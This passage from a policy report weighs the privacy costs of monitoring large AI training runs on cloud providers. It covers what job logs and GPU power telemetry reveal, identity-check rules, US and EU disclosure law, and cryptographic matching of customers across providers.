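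| 704 | b1 | 8,192 | 1 June | 19 June | Node failure |
| 705 | b1 | 8,192 | 19 June | 31 July | Completed |
| 706 | c1 | 512 | 3 August | 24 August | Completed |
| 707 | d1 | 2,048 | 1 September | | Running |

A competitor who obtained this log could learn a lot from it. The jobs in May get steadily larger, so the developer was probably testing its method at small scale before paying for a much larger run. Jobs 704 and 705 have the same name and size, and one started the day the other failed, so they look like a single training run. It used 8,192 GPUs for 60 days, or 11.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $24 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

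The competitor could also guess the model's size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter. If this developer used the same ratio, the earlier formula gives:

1.7 × 10^25 = 6 × P × 39P, so P ≈ 2.7 × 10^11, or 270 billion parameters

A wrong guess about utilisation doesn't change the estimated parameter count much, because the estimate depends on the square root of the compute. Any utilisation between 20% and 60% gives 190 to 330 billion parameters. The assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters matters far more. Meta trained its 8B model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and with that ratio the estimate would be only 39 billion.

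The dates are more reliable. Job 706 looks like fine-tuning, and job 707, which has no end date, looks like a service for customers. The competitor could infer that a launch was coming in September and move its own launch earlier. Later changes in the number of GPUs serving customers would hint at how well the product was selling. If the log also had Slurm's user column, a recruiter could see which engineers ran the biggest jobs.

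The developer's cloud provider already has most of this information from billing, even when the provider sells competing models. The objection is to sharing it more widely. Egan and Heim argue that targeted controls on cloud computing don't require a trade-off with privacy because providers already have usage data. That is true of collecting the data but not of passing it on, because a company that accepts itemised billing hasn't agreed to let a government see the records.

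Reporting only the largest runs wouldn't satisfy these developers, since the details of those runs are the most valuable to competitors. Reporting less about each run would help more. A provider could tell the regulator only that a customer had passed 10^25 FLOP in a given quarter, and keep the log in case of an investigation. Developers in the EU already have to notify the Commission when a model reaches that threshold, so the report would reveal little new information.

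### What power and telemetry readings add

Telemetry can reveal details that the log leaves out. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded a GPU's power draw and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes while it ran one of eight published language models. They did not need administrator rights. They used the readings to identify which of four families the model belonged to, with an average accuracy of 89%. In the two families they examined further, they identified the number of layers or attention heads (components that relate words to each other) every time. Running other programs on the same GPU made little difference to the results.

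These were small models doing inference, and the classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained to recognize, so it could not have identified the design of an unfamiliar one. But training jobs leak information too, as Tang and colleagues showed by identifying neural network designs from GPU readings.

Research on power and temperature readings casts some doubt on the claim that telemetry protects privacy. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings "content-agnostic" because the monitor never accesses the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers). But power and temperature are two of the nine, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered hyperparameters from those two alone, though with more frequent readings. The nine readings seem to protect the training text but may reveal something about the model's design.

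Outside power meters pose a milder version of the problem. At a large site, the start of a training run may be obvious. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training Llama 3.1 405B caused power swings of tens of megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to show that a meter for a whole facility could pick up the rhythm of the training steps, about one per second. That rhythm varies with the model's size and how the developer divides the work among chips. A competitor might use it to test a guess about the model, but the paper didn't investigate this.

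Power readings can even reveal information about a model's users. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a type of model that keeps a compressed numerical summary of earlier conversation. The summary affects which parts of the model run next, and so how long the GPU stays busy. Using an ordinary account on the same machine, the researchers sent harmless requests to the service and measured the GPU's total power. Without seeing the conversations, they could estimate a user's age with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. This is a small improvement, and it came from a controlled test with synthetic users.

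More detailed readings could pose a greater privacy risk. In *TranScope*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) used a processor's internal counters and power draw to tell with 98% accuracy whether a text resembled a model's training data. They ran small models on a machine they controlled, so the method wouldn't work on ordinary cluster telemetry. Their result is still a reason to collect only the kinds of readings a classifier needs.

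A provider could reduce the risk by running the classifier itself, reporting only the probability that a job was training, and deleting the raw readings soon afterward. This would make it harder for the regulator to check whether the classifier had made a mistake.

### Identity checks and surveillance

Most published objections on behalf of individuals concern the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on foreign cloud customers. The rule never took effect.

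The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and cloud companies, said a provider would have to check every customer to find out which ones were foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, noted that foreign visitors can get American driver's licences, so a licence doesn't prove that its holder is a citizen or permanent resident. It said providers would probably ask for a passport, green card or birth certificate, and many would keep copies to show auditors. Providers would also have to keep foreign customers' payment details and login times for two years after an account closed or was last used.

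CDT worried about journalists and dissidents, and wanted providers to destroy Americans' documents promptly after checking them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was also concerned about people in repressive countries who depend on private forums and file storage. It cited a presidential advisory committee's warning that demand for stolen identities would grow because criminals would need them to open accounts. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the checks would threaten free speech online. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such requirements ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale and asked for a "risk-based, privacy-conscious approach".

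Egan and Heim's threshold is high enough to avoid most of these objections. A journalist with a $20 server would never come close to 10^25 FLOP. The people affected would be the directors and major owners of a fairly small number of companies, who would still have to hand over their home addresses and identity document numbers.

But this protection lasts only as long as the threshold stays high. Better algorithms give governments a reason to lower it, and MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s would already cover many university laboratories. A law could require the legislature to approve any reduction, though the regulator would then respond more slowly to new risks.

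The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also objected that providers can't monitor customers' workloads and so can't know who is training a model. That may be true of many of its members, which are mostly small and medium-sized businesses. The objection is less convincing for companies that rent out thousands of AI chips, because Heim and colleagues found that these providers largely have the non-confidential data needed to estimate a job's size and type. The coalition suggested letting providers rely on customers' own statements about their models. This would protect privacy, but customers could easily abuse it unless someone checked the statements.

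### What the law lets a provider disclose

American law already restricts what a cloud provider can tell the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. It bars them from giving the government information about a customer without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies, such as the one for imminent danger to life.

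The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report some customers within 15 days, without legal process. Salgado and Litt concluded in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (2024) that this appeared to conflict with the Stored Communications Act, and that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. Salgado used to direct law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt was the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. CDT agreed and added that the government might need a court order, not just a subpoena, to get customers' internet addresses.

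The Act protects information "pertaining to a subscriber or customer", which seems to include job logs. Congress could solve the problem by requiring the reports by law. Without such a law, an agency with subpoena power could request one customer's records at a time. A state could also require large developers to let their providers share the records, though a court might doubt whether consent counts if a company can't refuse it.

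The restriction applies only to disclosures to the government, so the Act would probably allow providers to compare job records with each other. It also covers only services offered to the public, so it wouldn't protect the logs of a company that trains models on its own chips.

A developer may learn that the government has asked for its records. *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order* describes a 2025 ruling that a court, not the government, must decide whether a subpoena under the Act stays secret from the user.

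The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers data about people, so it applies to a job record that includes the username dkim, but generally not to one that shows only that a company used 1,024 GPUs. Organisations may collect only the personal data they need, and CDT notes that they often have to delete data they no longer use. An EU law requiring providers to report large training runs would give them a legal basis for including names, but an American law alone would not. The simplest solution is to leave individual users out of the reports, since a compute threshold applies to companies.

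Contracts matter most for voluntary schemes. Cloud contracts typically promise confidentiality but allow disclosures that the law requires. A provider could therefore comply with a reporting law, but might need its customers' permission to join a voluntary pool. Resellers may also object. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says resellers guard their customer lists closely and would suffer commercially if they had to share those lists with the cloud companies that supply them.

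### Foreign customers and governments

In December 2013 the US government served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored on a server in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. The government argued that the warrant was valid because Microsoft could retrieve the emails from the United States (Daskal 2017, *Access to Data Across Borders*). Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which extends American legal demands to data that a provider controls in other countries. So if a French ministry trained a model in an American company's Paris data center, US officials with the right legal process might be able to get the job log. The GDPR restricts such transfers when they include personal data, so the provider could be unable to comply with both laws.

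AWS warned that the 2024 proposal could drive customers to foreign clouds or to their own, less secure machines (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but Heim and colleagues, who support oversight, also acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has made the complaint more concrete, because a data center in Norway may now have to investigate who owns its customers to satisfy an American agency.

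Each country could instead keep the records of its own companies and answer only agreed questions from abroad, such as whether any training run had passed 10^25 FLOP. This might work between allies, but rivals would have little reason to believe each other's answers and would want the technical evidence that customers consider most intrusive.

### Numbers instead of names

The customer numbers that Seferis and Fist suggest for a shared pool would protect a small customer among thousands of others. They would give much less protection to the developer in the invented log, because few companies can use 8,192 GPUs for two months. If one of those companies launched a model in September, anyone with access to the pool could guess its number and then look up everything else it had done under that number.

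The numbers also have to be hard to reverse. If each provider hashed an American company's nine-digit tax number, someone who obtained the pool could hash all billion possible tax numbers on an ordinary computer in minutes and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this, but whoever held the key could still identify every customer.

### Matching customers without sharing lists

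Providers could avoid a shared pool by using private set intersection, a method for finding the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the others. For example, two providers could each list the customers that have used more than 10^24 FLOP and learn only which customers appear on both lists.

1. They agree on how to identify a customer, such as by its ultimate parent's registration number, and on a formula that turns each identifier into a large number.
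2. Each provider picks a secret number, uses it to scramble its own list, and sends the result to the other.
3. Each scrambles the list it receives a second time, with its own secret.
4. They compare the two doubly scrambled lists. A value that appears on both belongs to a customer they share.

To scramble a number, a provider raises it to the power of its secret, divides the result by an agreed prime number and keeps the remainder. The method works because the order of the two scramblings doesn't matter. Suppose the prime is 23, the customer's number is 5, and the secrets are 3 for A and 4 for B:

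- On A's list, 5^3 = 125, which leaves 10. B then calculates 10^4 = 10,000, which leaves **18**.
- On B's list, 5^4 = 625, which leaves 4. A then calculates 4^3 = 64, which also leaves **18**.

A customer whose number was 7 would become 16, so it wouldn't match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and neither provider can feasibly undo the other's scrambling. The providers can also choose how much a match reveals. A learns which customers they share if B returns A's entries in their original order, but only how many they share if B shuffles the entries first.

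A match shows that a customer uses both clouds, but not how much computing it does in total. To find the total, the providers could use encryption that allows numbers to be added without decrypting them. Suppose the customer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP at A and 7 × 10^24 at B. Each provider encrypts its figure so that only the regulator can read it, and an independent party adds the two encrypted figures. The regulator decrypts only the total, 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. The independent party has to keep the separate encrypted figures from the regulator, whose key could decrypt them too.

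These techniques already exist. In 2019 Google released free software that uses them to match two lists and add up numbers attached to the matches. *Penrose* (2025) describes a system that combines encrypted performance readings from many people's GPUs, so that chip designers can study overall patterns without seeing what any one person ran. Regulators face a similar problem.

Providers could match network traffic in the same way, to find jobs that exchange data across two clouds. For each hour, each provider would list the pairs of IP addresses that exchanged a lot of data. If a machine at provider A sent a lot of data to one at provider B, the same pair and hour would be on both lists. Neither provider would learn about the other's unrelated traffic. A developer could defeat this by routing the data through a server elsewhere, because A and B would then record different pairs.

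Customer matching, like a shared pool, depends on reliable identity checks. A provider could also abuse it by adding competitors' customers to its own list to find out which of them use A. To prevent that, the regulator could give every verified customer a signed token and allow providers to enter only customers whose tokens they hold. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Ten providers form 45 pairs, but the 84 GPU clouds that Nanos and colleagues rated would form 3,486, so a large scheme would probably need a central server to do the matching.

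### Where privacy and enforcement conflict

A high threshold protects privacy, but detecting training runs that have been split up requires information about much smaller jobs. With private matching, the regulator would learn about fewer of the customers running these jobs, but every provider would still have to measure and classify the jobs.

Encryption can also hinder classification. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that without confidential computing, a cloud operator with enough access can read a customer's prompts and model weights in memory. When Chaudhuri and colleagues told NVIDIA about their attack, the company replied that telemetry should be off in security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Following this advice would better protect a customer's model but leave the provider's classifier without telemetry. The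 provider would have to fall back on billing records and outside power meters, or the chips would need to run the classifier internally and release only its signed result.

Deleting records early makes them harder to steal or misuse, but an auditor may need them if later fine-tuning takes a model over a compute threshold. A hash of the deleted records wouldn't help, since nobody can recover GPU-hours from a hash. The provider could keep a single total for each model and delete the records of individual jobs, but the auditor couldn't then check the total.

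Verification conflicts most with confidentiality when somebody disputes the records. Shavit's method for proving what a training run did requires the training data and saved copies of the weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Private matching can spare most customers from an investigation, but an investigator who finds a suspicious match will want to see the underlying logs.

### The danger of a central register

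A government register of large training runs would attract thieves, who could use the list of machines in each job and the job's end date to work out where to look for a newly trained model. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that large collections of customer data invite both cyberattacks and government demands. Data can also leak without a skilled attacker, as in a 2026 case mentioned by Fu and colleagues, in which one misconfigured system exposed hundreds of millions of messages between people and AI assistants.

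The government could also misuse the register. An official could look up which companies were training models for a political opponent, or pass a foreign competitor's schedule to a favoured domestic company. If the same agency could stop jobs, it could halt a critic's training run and cite a safety concern that outsiders could not check. Researchers might avoid politically awkward projects even if nobody abused the system.

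Baker and colleagues want stronger verification but accept that it could centralise information and power. They recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and being cautious with tools that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A legislature could go further by giving one agency the records and another the power to stop training, and by requiring court approval before officials look up a particular company.

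It may be safest to split the register among providers. Each could keep its own logs and regularly send the regulator only hashes of them, so that nobody could change a record undetected before an investigation. But dozens of companies would each have to protect their logs, and some would do it badly. Industry could also run the matching itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a "consortium" approach, in which providers that acted together against abuse might earn an exemption from identity checks. Such a group would give the government less access to the records but would give developers' competitors more, since several of the largest cloud companies also train their own models.
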